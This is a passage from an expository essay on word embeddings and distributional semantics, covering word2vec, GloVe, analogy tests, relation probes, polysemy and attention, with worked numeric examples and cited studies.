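The proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others, which is never true in practice. With only a few hundred dimensions, the dot products can't all reach their best values. Word2vec's objective gives more weight to frequent pairs, so the errors on rare pairs can be larger, whereas ordinary SVD weights every cell equally.

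Levy and Goldberg measured how close each method came to the best possible value of word2vec's objective. With k = 1, word2vec missed it by 31.4% with 100 dimensions and by 7.4% with 1,000. A table of PMI values with the negative ones set to 0 missed it by only 0.00009%. The next table shows each method's best results on other tasks, using 1,000 dimensions for word2vec and SVD. The first column is the correlation with people's ratings of how similar words are, and the other two are accuracy on analogy questions.

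| Method | Similarity ratings | Mixed analogies | Grammatical analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive PMI after subtracting log k | 0.687 | 65.5% | 46.6% |
| The same table reduced by SVD | 0.691 | 56.7% | 44.8% |
| Word2vec | 0.666 | 61.9% | 62.7% |

Getting closer to the optimum therefore did not reliably make the vectors more useful. Word2vec did much better on grammatical analogies, such as "good" is to "best" as "smart" is to "smartest". Levy and Goldberg suspect this is because grammar depends on common words such as "the" and "had", which word2vec weights more heavily.

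### What GloVe changes

GloVe, which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014, counts all the pairs first and then fits vectors to the logarithms of the counts. It minimises

Σ f(#(w, c)) · (w · c + b_w + b_c − log #(w, c))²

where b_w and b_c are extra numbers, called biases, that it learns for each word and each context. The weight f is 0 for pairs that never occur, so the program can skip them. It rises with the count and stops at 1, which prevents very common pairs from dominating. *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding* (2018) describes GloVe as an implicit factorisation of the table of log counts, and word2vec as a factorisation of PMI.

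The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the biases can account for how common each word is. In the earlier example, the count for "cat" and "pet" is 8, and log₂ 8 = 3. If the bias for "cat" is log₂ 10 and the bias for "pet" is log₂ 16 − log₂ 40, they add up to 2. The dot product must then be 1, which is the PMI. GloVe learns its biases freely, so they need not take these values. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) treats SVD of a PMI table, GloVe and skip-gram as three methods related to the same matrix.

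### How the structure arises during training

Levy and Goldberg's proof identifies the table that word2vec would reproduce with unlimited dimensions, but it leaves open which compressed version word2vec learns. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) answered this question for a close approximation of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They simplified the objective and gave each word one vector instead of two. With a suitable weighting of pairs, the table that this version factorises has the entries

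M(w, c) = [P(w, c) − P(w) P(c)] / ½[P(w, c) + P(w) P(c)]

For "cat" and "pet" this is (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.15 = 0.67, close to the PMI of 0.69. For a pair that never occurs it is −2, whereas PMI is minus infinity. Unseen pairs therefore can't take up most of the model's capacity, as they do when a program tries to fit PMI directly by least squares.

If the vectors start close to zero, training learns the directions of this table one at a time, beginning with the strongest. The time a direction takes to emerge is approximately

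τ = (1/λ) ln(λ / s²)

where λ is the direction's strength and s² is how much the vectors initially vary along it. If s² is 0.01, a direction of strength 2 takes about 2.6 units of training time and one of strength 1 takes about 4.6. The process continues until the vectors have no dimensions left. When Karkada and colleagues trained their version on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the strongest directions corresponded to broad topics, and the vectors developed much as word2vec's do.

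In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) argue that training a language model to predict the next token also amounts to factorising a table. Each row is a word and each column is a whole preceding context. Each cell records whether the word ever follows the context, not how often, and each column is then adjusted to average zero. In their example, which uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the strongest direction in the table separated plants from animals, and the second strongest separated mammals from other animals. Their analysis predicts that training picks up stronger directions faster, so broad distinctions should come before fine ones.

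Zhao and Thrampoulidis assume that the model can give each context any vector, and that vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are words. Real language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, and their layers restrict which vectors a context can have. The result is therefore an idealisation, although it matches the findings about what word2vec learns first.

*Context Staircase*, by Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), provides evidence from a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 36 billion tokens. For 200 common tokens, they recorded how often every other token came next. They then checked whether tokens with similar records also had similar embeddings. The agreement rose quickly from almost nothing, peaked early in training and then fell to a stable level. Yao and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the embeddings were capturing patterns that involve more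 of the context.

The same sequence appeared in small networks trained on arithmetic. In ordinary addition, each number leads to a different range of answers, so the answers alone carry some information about the number. The embeddings soon formed a numerical order. In modular addition, where the total wraps around as on a clock, every number leads to every answer equally often. The embeddings at first all pointed in nearly the same direction, and they separated only once the network began to use both numbers together. One network, which had attention but no feed-forward layers, developed structured embeddings for modular addition but still failed to learn the task.

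Yao and colleagues also examined the next-token records without any embeddings. They projected the records for several groups of tokens onto a few dimensions and plotted them. Numbers lay along a curve in roughly numerical order, and the days of the week formed a circle in the right sequence. Colours, family roles, countries and programming languages formed separate clusters. The plots cover only selected groups, but they suggest that simple counts of which token comes next contain this structure before any network training.

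Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain where such circles come from in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They show that how strongly two months are associated in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. A simplified example with four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Suppose that each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. The following vectors have exactly these dot products:

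- winter = (1, 0)
- spring = (0, 1)
- summer = (−1, 0)
- autumn = (0, −1)

Along their two strongest directions, the vectors for the twelve months follow a cosine wave and a sine wave over the year, so they form a circle in calendar order. Any other set of vectors with the same dot products is a rotated or reflected copy. Historical years do not repeat in a cycle, so their vectors form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found both shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of a large language model.

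When the researchers removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia table and computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the correct order (leaving out "May", which is also a verb). Other words supplied the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" shows the opposite pattern. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help.

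This fits Saussure's view that a sign's place depends on the whole system, since the relation between "January" and "July" remains even without direct evidence about the pair. But the explanation also relies on something outside language. People write about skiing alongside December because it snows then, so the circle in the vectors reflects the actual year as well as the relations among words.

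### Why opposites come out close

Antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" fit many of the same sentences, which causes trouble for any method that relies on shared contexts. Consider another invented table, with 20 pairs for each word:

| Word | water | summer | winter | train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| cold | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| late | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| early | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

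The PMI vectors for "hot" and "cold" have a cosine of 0.84, while those for "hot" and "late" have a cosine of −0.73. "Late" and "early" get identical vectors, just as "car" and "truck" did. The vectors for "hot" and "cold" differ in the columns for summer and winter, but the columns for water and trains affect the cosine much more.

Adding contexts solved the problem for "car" and "truck", and would also separate "late" from "early". It helps less with antonyms in general, because most added contexts will also suit both words. "Hot" and "cold" would still be closer to each other than to most of the vocabulary, and the nearest neighbours of "hot" may include "cold" as well as "warm". This is a serious fault in a program that must tell whether a review is favourable or whether prices rose or fell.

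"Hot" and "cold" are alike in most respects, because both are adjectives and both describe temperature. They differ in one respect that matters a great deal to speakers, but cosine similarity cannot give that difference extra weight. It is therefore a mistake to read cosine similarity as a measure of synonymy. The high similarity of antonyms does not refute the distributional hypothesis, since they do occur in somewhat different contexts.

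Osgood's ratings do not have this weakness for words such as "good" and "bad", because people rated words on a scale from one to the other. A programmer can add similar information to an embedding, for instance by taking pairs of antonyms from a thesaurus and pushing their vectors apart. Text also contains some direct clues in phrases that often join opposites, such as "hot or cold" and "neither early nor late". A standard co-occurrence table does not fully capture these clues, because it records that "hot" occurred near "cold" but not that "or" stood between them.

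## Semantic relations as directions and arrangements

Cosine similarity measures how alike two words are overall, but words also have specific relations to each other. A queen is the female counterpart of a king, Paris is the capital of France, and a wheel is part of a car. If word vectors capture such relations, word pairs with the same relation should share some geometric pattern.

### The analogy test

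The simplest pattern would be a shared difference. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig reported that

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Rearranging this gives queen − king ≈ woman − man. Researchers call these differences offsets. If the two offsets are equal, the four word vectors form a parallelogram, and the direction from "man" to "woman" can stand for the relation between a masculine word and its feminine counterpart.

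To test this, a program receives a question such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". It calculates king − man + woman and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. A widely used set has 19,544 such questions, covering capitals, currencies, plurals, comparatives and other relations. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) found that answers based on one set of word2vec vectors were right 60% of the time, while random guesses would almost never be right.

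However, this test usually excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. When Linzen allowed them, the word closest to the result of a calculation like king − man + woman was the one in the position of "king" 93% of the time and the one in the position of "woman" another 5%.

Excluding the words in the question is fair, because a person would also rule them out. But it lets a program succeed without a consistent offset if "queen" is already the nearest neighbour of "king". Linzen tested this with a program that ignored the first pair of words and always gave the nearest neighbour of the third. It got about 24% of all questions right, and 70% of those about plurals. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it gave the right plural 45% of the time.

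Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, explain this with some algebra. Write b for "king", b\* for "queen", o₁ for woman − man and o₂ for queen − king. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, the score for "queen" is

(b + o₁) · b\* = b · b\* + o₁ · b + o₁ · o₂

Only the last term compares the two offsets. The first term measures how similar "king" and "queen" are, and it was by far the largest in the word2vec vectors that Fournier and colleagues examined.

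The same algebra shows how similar the offsets must be for "queen" to beat "king". If all the word vectors have length 1, the condition is o₁ · o₂ > 1 − b · b\*. The squared length of o₂ is 2(1 − b · b\*), so if the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must be above 0.5. Average cosines in the word2vec vectors were well below that:

| Kind of relation | Example | Accuracy, question words excluded | Accuracy, question words allowed | Average cosine between offsets | Pairing consistency |
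|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | dog, dogs | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Word formation | happy, unhappy | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Facts about the world | France, Paris | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Dictionary relations | hot, cold | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.03 | 0.54 |

(Accuracy on facts about the world does not fall, perhaps because a word in the question is sometimes the right answer, as when two animals make the same sound.)

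The last column deals with a further problem, which is that offsets can be similar even when the vectors do not record which word goes with which. Take these invented vectors:

- France = (1, 0, 0) and Paris = (1, 0, 3)
- China = (0, 1, 0) and Beijing = (0, 1, 3)

The offsets from each country to its own capital are identical. The mismatched offsets from France to Beijing, (−1, 1, 3), and from China to Paris, (1, −1, 3), are also similar, with a cosine of 0.64, because all the capitals lie in roughly the same direction from all the countries. In the real vectors, randomly pairing words from different categories of facts gave offsets with an average cosine of 0.26, higher than the 0.20 for correct pairs.

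Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the offsets of correct pairs with those of shuffled pairs. Their measure, pairing consistency, is the probability that two offsets from correct pairs are more alike than two from shuffled pairs, so a score of 0.5 is chance. By this measure, word2vec has consistent directions for grammatical endings. Its vectors separate countries from capitals but only weakly encode which capital belongs to which country, and synonyms and antonyms score barely above chance. The original claim was right about some relations, although the usual test is poor evidence for it.

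### How attributes produce parallelograms

The next puzzle is why training on neighbouring words should produce parallel offsets at all. Korchinski and colleagues derive them from their assumption that a word's attributes affect co-occurrence independently. If there are d attributes, such as royal or female, each either present (+1) or absent (−1), then

P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) = R₁ × R₂ × … × R_d

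R₁ depends only on whether words i and j have the first attribute, R₂ on whether they have the second, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each attribute makes a separate contribution to the PMI. If a and b are the two words' values for attribute k, that contribution always has the form

log R_k = δ_k + η_k(a + b) + γ_k ab

where δ_k, η_k and γ_k are fixed numbers. Every row of the PMI table is therefore a weighted sum of the same d + 1 lists, one for each attribute and one that is constant. In mathematical terms, the table has rank at most d + 1. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, but nine dimensions are enough to reproduce the table exactly.

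Each word's vector is then a fixed starting point plus or minus one fixed step for each attribute, which makes it an affine function of the attributes. "King" and "man" differ only in the step for royalty, as do "queen" and "woman", so their four vectors form an exact parallelogram.

For example, suppose words have two attributes, royalty and gender. Suppose also that two words occur together 1.6 times as often as expected by chance if they match on royalty, and 0.4 times as often if they don't. For gender, the figures are 4/3 and 2/3.

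| Pair | Ratio to chance | PMI (base 2) | PMI without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| king and king | 1.6 × 4/3 = 2.13 | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| king and queen | 1.6 × 2/3 = 1.07 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| king and man | 0.4 × 4/3 = 0.53 | −0.91 | −0.5 |
| king and woman | 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27 | −1.91 | −1.5 |

The last column leaves out a constant of −0.41, which is the same for every pair and so does not help to distinguish the words. The following vectors have exactly these dot products:

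- king = (1, −0.71)
- queen = (1, 0.71)
- man = (−1, −0.71)
- woman = (−1, 0.71)

Then king − man + woman = (1, 0.71), which is exactly the vector for "queen".

If the ratios are used without logarithms, king − man + woman no longer equals queen. Each vector then needs a third number for the combination of royalty and gender, which is 0.45 for "queen" and "man" and −0.45 for "king" and "woman". In king − man + woman, this number is −1.34 instead of the 0.45 for "queen". The cosine between woman − man and queen − king falls from 1 to 0.25.

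In real vocabularies, most combinations of attributes have no word. Korchinski and colleagues simulated this with 12 attributes, keeping only 15% of the possible words and adding random noise to the table. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions.

Their model also explains a surprising experimental result. Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos showed in 2020 that gender analogies still work when no training sentence contains both members of a pair, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". In the attribute model, each word has only one counterpart that differs in gender alone, so with eight attributes, deleting all these pairs affects 256 of the table's 65,536 cells, or 0.4%. Gender also affects how often "king" occurs near "father", "actress" and every other word with a gender, and those cells remain. When Korchinski and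 colleagues deleted the relevant pairs from a table based on Wikipedia, accuracy fell only slightly.

This account explains regular relations in terms of features. "Female counterpart of" is a change in one attribute, and the attributes come from psychological experiments in which people listed the properties of things. The success of analogies therefore doesn't especially support the relational theory of meaning, since a feature theorist could predict it just as well. It doesn't refute the relational theory either, because attributes enter the calculation only through their effect on which words occur together. A relational theorist can treat "royal" as a name for a pattern in those co-occurrences.

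Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model gives each word only one list of attributes, which does not suit a word like "bank", which has several meanings. They also acknowledge that it ignores that attributes can form hierarchies.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers who study large language models have extended the idea of a gender direction to concepts in general. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept as a direction that stays roughly the same whatever else varies. Many methods for detecting a concept inside a model, or for making the model produce more of it, rely on this hypothesis. Engineers estimate the direction from some examples and then apply it to other examples.

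Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, measure how closely the hypothesis holds by the cosine between offsets such as king − queen and man − woman. They write that this cosine rarely reaches 1 in practice and can fall as well as rise during training.

To find out what determines it, they analysed a simple network that learns about objects with two attributes, shape and colour. The important quantity is ν, the strength of the combination of the two attributes divided by the strength of the attribute of interest. If ν describes the network's own vectors, the cosine between offsets is (1 − ν) / (1 + ν). In the king and queen example without logarithms, ν is 0.2 / 0.33 = 0.6, which gives the same 0.25 as before. At the end of training, the cosine is

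(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x describes the inputs and ν_y the answers that the network has to learn. If ν_x is 0.6 and ν_y is 0.15, the cosine ends at 0.54. It reaches 1 if either is zero, for example when the network has to report shape and colour separately. This formula holds exactly only for their simplified network, but it gives a reason to expect some concepts to have much more consistent directions than others.

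### Relations that cannot be offsets

Some relations cannot correspond to a single offset, however good the vectors are:

- **Many-to-one relations.** If adding the same offset to "Chicago" and "Sacramento" gave "Illinois" and "California", adding it to "Los Angeles" would also have to give "California". "Los Angeles" and "Sacramento" would then need identical vectors.
- **Symmetric relations.** If adding an offset to "hot" gave "cold", and adding the same offset to "cold" gave "hot", then adding it twice would change nothing. The offset would have to be zero.
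- **Transitive relations.** A robin is a bird, a bird is an animal, and so a robin is an animal. If one offset leads from "robin" to "bird" and from "bird" to "animal", getting from "robin" to "animal" takes twice that offset.

Linzen's results include a likely case of the first problem. Accuracy on American cities and states was 69% when the answer was a state, but 17% when it was a city.

A relation can also be regular without being a constant offset. The earlier example of seasons had winter = (1, 0), spring = (0, 1), summer = (−1, 0) and autumn = (0, −1). A quarter turn, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x), takes each season to the next. But the offset from winter to spring is (−1, 1) and the offset from summer to autumn is the opposite, (1, −1), so an analogy test based on offsets would miss this relation.

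Karkada and colleagues, who traced the circle of months to a symmetry in the text, apply the same reasoning to places. If the co-occurrence of two cities depends on the distance between them, a weighted sum of the numbers in a city's vector can recover its latitude or longitude. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to a much wider range of symmetries. Its examples include major and minor chords, whose co-occurrence statistics stay the same when all the chords are transposed or inverted. The proof implies that embeddings learned from chords should contain the circle of fifths from music theory.

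### Six relations between nouns

Offsets are therefore too narrow a test for relations in general. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, used a more flexible one. They trained a small classifier, or probe, to take the vectors for two nouns and identify the relation between them. It calculates a score for each relation r,

score = wᵀ W_r v

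where w and v are the two word vectors and W_r is a matrix that the probe learns for that relation. Unlike an offset, this can handle both symmetric and asymmetric relations. Suppose robin = (1, 0), bird = (0, 1), and the matrix multiplies the first number of w by the second number of v. The score is 1 for "robin" followed by "bird" and 0 for the reverse order.

The probe had to distinguish six relations, as well as pairs of unrelated words:

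- hypernymy, from a word to a more general one (robin to bird)
- hyponymy, the reverse
- holonymy, from a part to the whole (leg to body)
- meronymy, the reverse
- synonymy
- antonymy

The nouns came from texts in which people had marked each word's sense. Cao and colleagues took word vectors from three kinds of language model: LLaMA, which predicts the next word; ModernBERT, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides; and LLaDA, a diffusion model that also uses the text on both sides. Their baseline was fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector.

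The main test used about 2.7 million triplets, each containing two word occurrences and their relation. No word appeared in both training and testing. This matters because in an earlier study by Abhilasha Ravichander and others, a probe for hypernymy was over 90% accurate when one of the two words had appeared in its training data, but under 60% when neither had.

The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's positive answers that were right with the share of true cases it found. Cao and colleagues subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors, so 0 means the real vectors worked no better than random ones.

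| Relation | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponymy | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Holonymy | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Meronymy | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

In all three language models, the probe identified the four asymmetric relations better than the two symmetric ones, but it identified none of the six well. It was much better at recognizing that two words were unrelated than at identifying how they were related.

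The probe scored even lower when it had to give the right answer for both orders of a pair. The best score was 0.18, for hypernymy in LLaMA, and synonymy never scored above 0.02. A further test, with 6.9 million triplets, checked whether a probe trained only on direct links, such as robin to bird and bird to animal, could also detect indirect ones, such as robin to animal. With LLaMA's vectors it had some success over two to six links, but its score fell below zero at nine links.

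Cao and colleagues conclude that learning from distribution does not guarantee learning semantic relations, and may work better for some relations than for others. They offer the result on synonymy as possible evidence against the distributional hypothesis, because synonyms should have the most similar contexts.

A shortage of examples could explain the low scores for antonymy, since its 95,066 triplets come from only 137 pairs of word senses. It explains the low scores for synonymy less easily, because synonymy had 1,637 pairs and holonymy only 353, yet holonymy scored higher in every model. The low scores for both antonymy and synonymy also fit the analogy results, in which antonyms and synonyms had the least consistent offsets.

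Another explanation is that asymmetric relations give the probe clues that synonymy does not. A hypernym is usually a general word, such as "object", and general words tend to occur in general contexts. The probe could therefore get some answers right by detecting that a word is general, without comparing the two words closely.

The experiment also cannot show that information about a relation is missing from the text, or even from the vectors. Cao and colleagues point out that their probe would miss any relation stored in a more complicated form, and that language models perform well on other tasks that require knowledge of word meanings. Their results support the claim that some relations are easier to read from the geometry than others. It is still unclear whether some relations are harder to learn from text.

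### Matching arrangements

Two groups of words can also match in their overall arrangement without sharing a direction. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed this idea in 1970 for mental representations. They argued that the mind's representation of a square need not be square, but should be more like its representation of a rectangle than its representation of a green flash. They called this a second-order isomorphism because the match is between the relations among the items, not between the items themselves.

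The following invented vectors match in this way:

- from icy to cool water = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- from cool to boiling water = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- from 1°C to 15°C = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- from 15°C to 100°C = (0, 0, 1, 1)

Each change in the water is at right angles to the matching change in temperature, so an analogy test would fail. But the cosine between the two changes is 0.71 in both groups.

Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, looked for this pattern inside Gemma 2, a small language model with about 2 billion parameters. To get a vector for "snow", for example, they averaged the model's internal activity on texts that mention snow and subtracted the average for texts that don't. They did this for 18 water words, including "ice", "steam" and "boiling water", and for every whole-degree temperature from −20°C to 110°C. The texts about water never gave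 a temperature in figures.

They then calculated 49 offsets, which they call moves, between colder and warmer water words, and the 49 matching moves between temperatures. Within each group, they compared every move with every other. Finally, they checked whether the pairs of moves most alike among the water words were also most alike among the temperatures.

The rank correlation between the two sets of comparisons was 0.62, where 1 means the same order. Randomly reassigning the water words to temperatures gave an average correlation of 0.31. That average is above zero because two moves that share a starting point or an end point are similar whichever words they involve. Only about 5% of the random assignments scored above 0.41. Matching moves had an average cosine of 0.07, so the agreement does not come from a shared direction for "warmer".

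This is good evidence that the arrangements match, but less clear evidence that the model connects water with temperature in particular. Karkada and colleagues showed that the words on any ordered scale will form a similar kind of curve if words closer together on the scale occur together more often. Water words might therefore also match words for people's ages or the floors of a building. Shuffling the labels does not test this, because it always compares the same two groups.

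Cowley and colleagues also tested three metaphors, and two are less open to that objection because their words do not form a scale. In "argument is war", "attack" corresponds to "criticise" and "surrender" to "concede". In "ideas are food", "digest" corresponds to "comprehend". The third was "importance is size". The texts used every word literally, and all three metaphors scored above chance. However, the result for food disappeared in the layer they mainly report when they removed a single pair of words. The results for temperature, war and size also held in two models with about 32 billion parameters.

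A test on professions was much less successful. Cowley and colleagues chose six roles in each of five professions, so that doctor, patient and clinic correspond to lawyer, client and law firm. These are textbook analogies, but only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions passed, and one of these, law and teaching, would fail under a stricter standard that corrects for the number of tests.

Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are too close together. Vectors for different professions were almost as similar as vectors for the same profession, which lets many other relations obscure the analogy. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and have not tested it separately. The raw correlations were high, from 0.77 to 0.92, but wrong pairings often had correlations nearly as high. Matching moves also pointed in more similar directions than chance would predict for all 10 pairs,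 with cosines from 0.25 to 0.55, so the model may represent these analogies partly as shared directions.

They suspect that models keep related groups in matching arrangements because this makes the groups easy to compare. For example, a model could find the temperature of boiling water with one simple mapping from all the water words to all the temperatures. So far they have shown only that the arrangements match. Showing that the model uses the match would require tracing the calculation inside it. Wes Gurnee and others did this in 2025 for a different task and found parts of a model that line up two curved arrangements before comparing them.

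## Words with several senses and vectors that depend on context

Methods such as word2vec give each word one static vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means a financial institution or the side of a river.

### Where the average falls

The vector for an ambiguous word lies roughly at the average of the vectors its senses would have if a program could learn them separately. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, proved this for a simplified model of how people produce text. If the two senses occur f₁ and f₂ times and have the vectors v₁ and v₂, the word's vector is approximately

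v = f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v₂

Suppose the money sense of "bank" is (1, 0) and the river sense is (0, 1). The result depends on how often people write about each:

| Share of uses about money | Vector for "bank" | Cosine with money sense | Cosine with river sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 80% | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 95% | (0.95, 0.05) | 1.00 | 0.05 |

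If the two senses of "bank" were equally common in the training text, the word's nearest neighbours would be a mixture of financial and river words. If one sense accounted for 95% of the uses, a list of neighbours would not show that "bank" has a second sense.

Arora and colleagues tested the formula on real text with artificial ambiguous words. They replaced both words in each random pair with one made-up word throughout Wikipedia, then trained new vectors. With 10 pairs, the cosine between the trained vector and the predicted average was about 0.9. It stayed above 0.7 even with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary. They tested real ambiguous words less directly, using sense vectors built from dictionary definitions and example sentences. The word vectors had cosines of 0.72 to 0.76 with the closest combination of their sense vectors.

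Such an average still contains information about the senses. Nobody could recover them from (0.8, 0.2) alone, because countless pairs of vectors have that average, but the vectors of other words narrow the possibilities. Arora and colleagues looked for about 2,000 directions that could be combined, at most five at a time, to approximate every word's vector. For "tie", one direction was close to "trousers" and "blouse", another to "scoreline" and "equaliser", and another to "wires" and "cables". Another, close to "soprano" and "baritone", was a mistake. In another test, the method chose four senses for each ambiguous word from a list of 20. It found 75% of the true senses, and 65% of its choices were right, about as well as non-native English speakers did on the same test.

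A static vector can therefore record which senses a word has, but not which sense a writer is using. Only the rest of the sentence can show that, as Hinton noted in 1986.

### One step of attention

A language model looks up each token's starting vector in a table, which can be very large. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) gives the example of a model with about 130,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers for each, or 537 million numbers to learn. The table gives "bank" the same starting vector in every sentence, and the model's layers then revise that vector.

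Attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, revises each token's vector according to its context. Ashish Vaswani and others introduced the transformer, a type of network, in 2017. Grindrod's *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024) explains attention simply for philosophers. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the second token affects the first, and the second token's value is what it contributes.

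Take the phrase "river bank", with bank = (0.8, 0.2) as before. Suppose that the query for "bank" is (1, 3) and that the two tokens have these keys and values:

| Token | Key | Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (0, 1) | (−0.7, 0.8) | 3 | 0.88 |
| bank | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.1) | 1 | 0.12 |

The model computes the new vector for "bank" as follows:

1. Take the dot product of the query with each key. This gives the scores, 3 and 1.
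2. Turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. The weight for "river" is e³ / (e³ + e¹) = 0.88.
3. Add up the values in proportion to their weights: 0.88 × (−0.7, 0.8) + 0.12 × (0.1, 0.1) = (−0.60, 0.72).
4. Add the result to the original vector: (0.8, 0.2) + (−0.60, 0.72) = (0.20, 0.92).

The vector's cosine with the river sense has risen from 0.24 to 0.98, and its cosine with the money sense has fallen from 0.97 to 0.21. In "savings bank", the value for "savings" could move the vector toward the money sense instead.

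These numbers are invented for illustration. A real model spreads the change over many layers, each with many sets of matrices working in parallel. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers with 96 sets in each. The matrices are the same for every word, so the model has no special rule for "bank". It also revises the vectors of unambiguous words. Grindrod points out that the vectors for "Birds fly" change if the previous sentence is "London is the capital of France."

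In models that predict the next token, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. In "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" therefore cannot reflect "river", and only the vectors of later tokens can contain the information about which kind of bank it is. Models that fill in missing words, such as BERT, do not have this limitation.

### Hinton's flexible blocks

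Hinton explains this process by comparing words to Lego blocks. According to *Geoffrey Hinton AI and Our Future*, a summary of one of his talks, the blocks have thousands of dimensions instead of three, and each can change shape to suit its context. Each block has gloves, and hands on long flexible arms. Understanding a sentence means changing the shapes of the words until the hands of some fit into the gloves of others. Another summary, *Geoffrey Hinton*, links this fitting of hands into gloves to the matching of queries with keys.

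Unlike a list of senses, the comparison shows that a word can take on any of a continuous range of shapes, and that its shape depends on the words around it, which are changing shape too.

The comparison is less accurate about how the fitting works. It suggests that all the words adjust to each other until they fit, but in a model that predicts the next token, earlier words cannot adjust to later ones. The model also never checks whether the words fit. It applies a fixed number of layers, and because the attention weights always add up to 1, it computes a new vector for every word even in a nonsensical sentence. Training rewards whatever combination of vectors leads to good predictions, and a person might not call that combination an understanding of the sentence. The comparison also doesn't explain what the finished structure is about, since the blocks connect only to other blocks.

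### How far apart the senses move

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through the layers of three models. They took pairs of sentences such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief", and measured the distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two vectors for the ambiguous word. In the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, the typical distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late layers. The distance was also largest in the middle layers of the two smaller models.

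The model's predictions of the next word, however, differed most in the late layers. When Scott and colleagues inserted the late-layer vector from one sentence into the other, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those for the first sentence. This was partly inevitable, because the model calculates its prediction from the vector they replaced. But it shows that two vectors with a fairly high cosine can still lead to very different predictions, so the cosine between late-layer vectors can understate how well a model distinguishes two senses.

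The distances are harder to interpret. All three models read only from left to right, so their vectors for "bank" in the example sentence "The bank of the river was muddy" reflect only "The bank". Some of the measured distance must therefore come from differences in the preceding words, whatever the sense. As a control, Scott and colleagues compared words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". In the middle layers of one model, the typical distance was 0.22 for these words and 0.55 for the ambiguous ones. A stricter control would have used the same sense of a word in two unrelated sentences.

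### What the input table contains

Several studies show that the input table contains much more than arbitrary labels, even though the later layers do so much that their weights could in principle store everything about meaning.

*LLaCO* (2026) reports that the average cosine between two tokens in the input tables of eight language models was between 0.016 and 0.030, so most pairs are almost at right angles, as one-hot vectors would be. But each token can have a few much closer neighbours. In a version of BERT, Grindrod found that the nearest neighbours of "horse" included "horses" (0.68), "dog" (0.43) and "cattle" (0.38). The neighbours of "rock" included "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk", so the input vector still mixes the two senses, as a word2vec vector would.

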